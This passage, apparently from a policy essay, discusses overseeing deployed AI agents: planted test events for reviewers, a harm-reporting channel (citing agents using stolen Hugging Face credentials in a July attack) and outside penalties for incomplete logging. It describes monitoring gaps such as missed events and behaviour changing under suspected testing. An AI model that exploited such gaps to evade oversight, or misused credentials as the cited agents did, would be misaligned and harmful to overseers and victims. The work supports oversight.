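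Planted events raise few privacy problems because they can use invented data, but they take up reviewers' time. If a company planted 100 events and its readers caught 90, the reviews would take 30 hours, and the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The rate could well be lower in practice, because people who suspect a test tend to behave differently. Before each test, the company should give an outsider a sealed list of the planted events, so that it cannot later dismiss a real incident as a test.

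Outsiders need a channel for reporting harm to someone who can find the session responsible. After the July attack, for example, OpenAI might have identified the agents much sooner by searching its transcripts for Hugging Face's stolen credentials. Staff would have to sort mistaken reports from real ones, and both sides might have to share confidential data. They could reduce the risk of exposing that data by exchanging only a few identifiers at first, such as a time and a credential that is no longer valid.

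Somebody outside the company must be able to penalize it for missing entries and ignored warnings. For example, a payment network could suspend a deployer's access, or a large customer could write penalties into its contract. As with Symantec, the penalty might also hurt innocent customers, so it may have to come in stages. It could also backfire if it came before enforced logging and a second writer, because a company that alone decides what goes in its log has a reason to record less if the entries can get it penalized.
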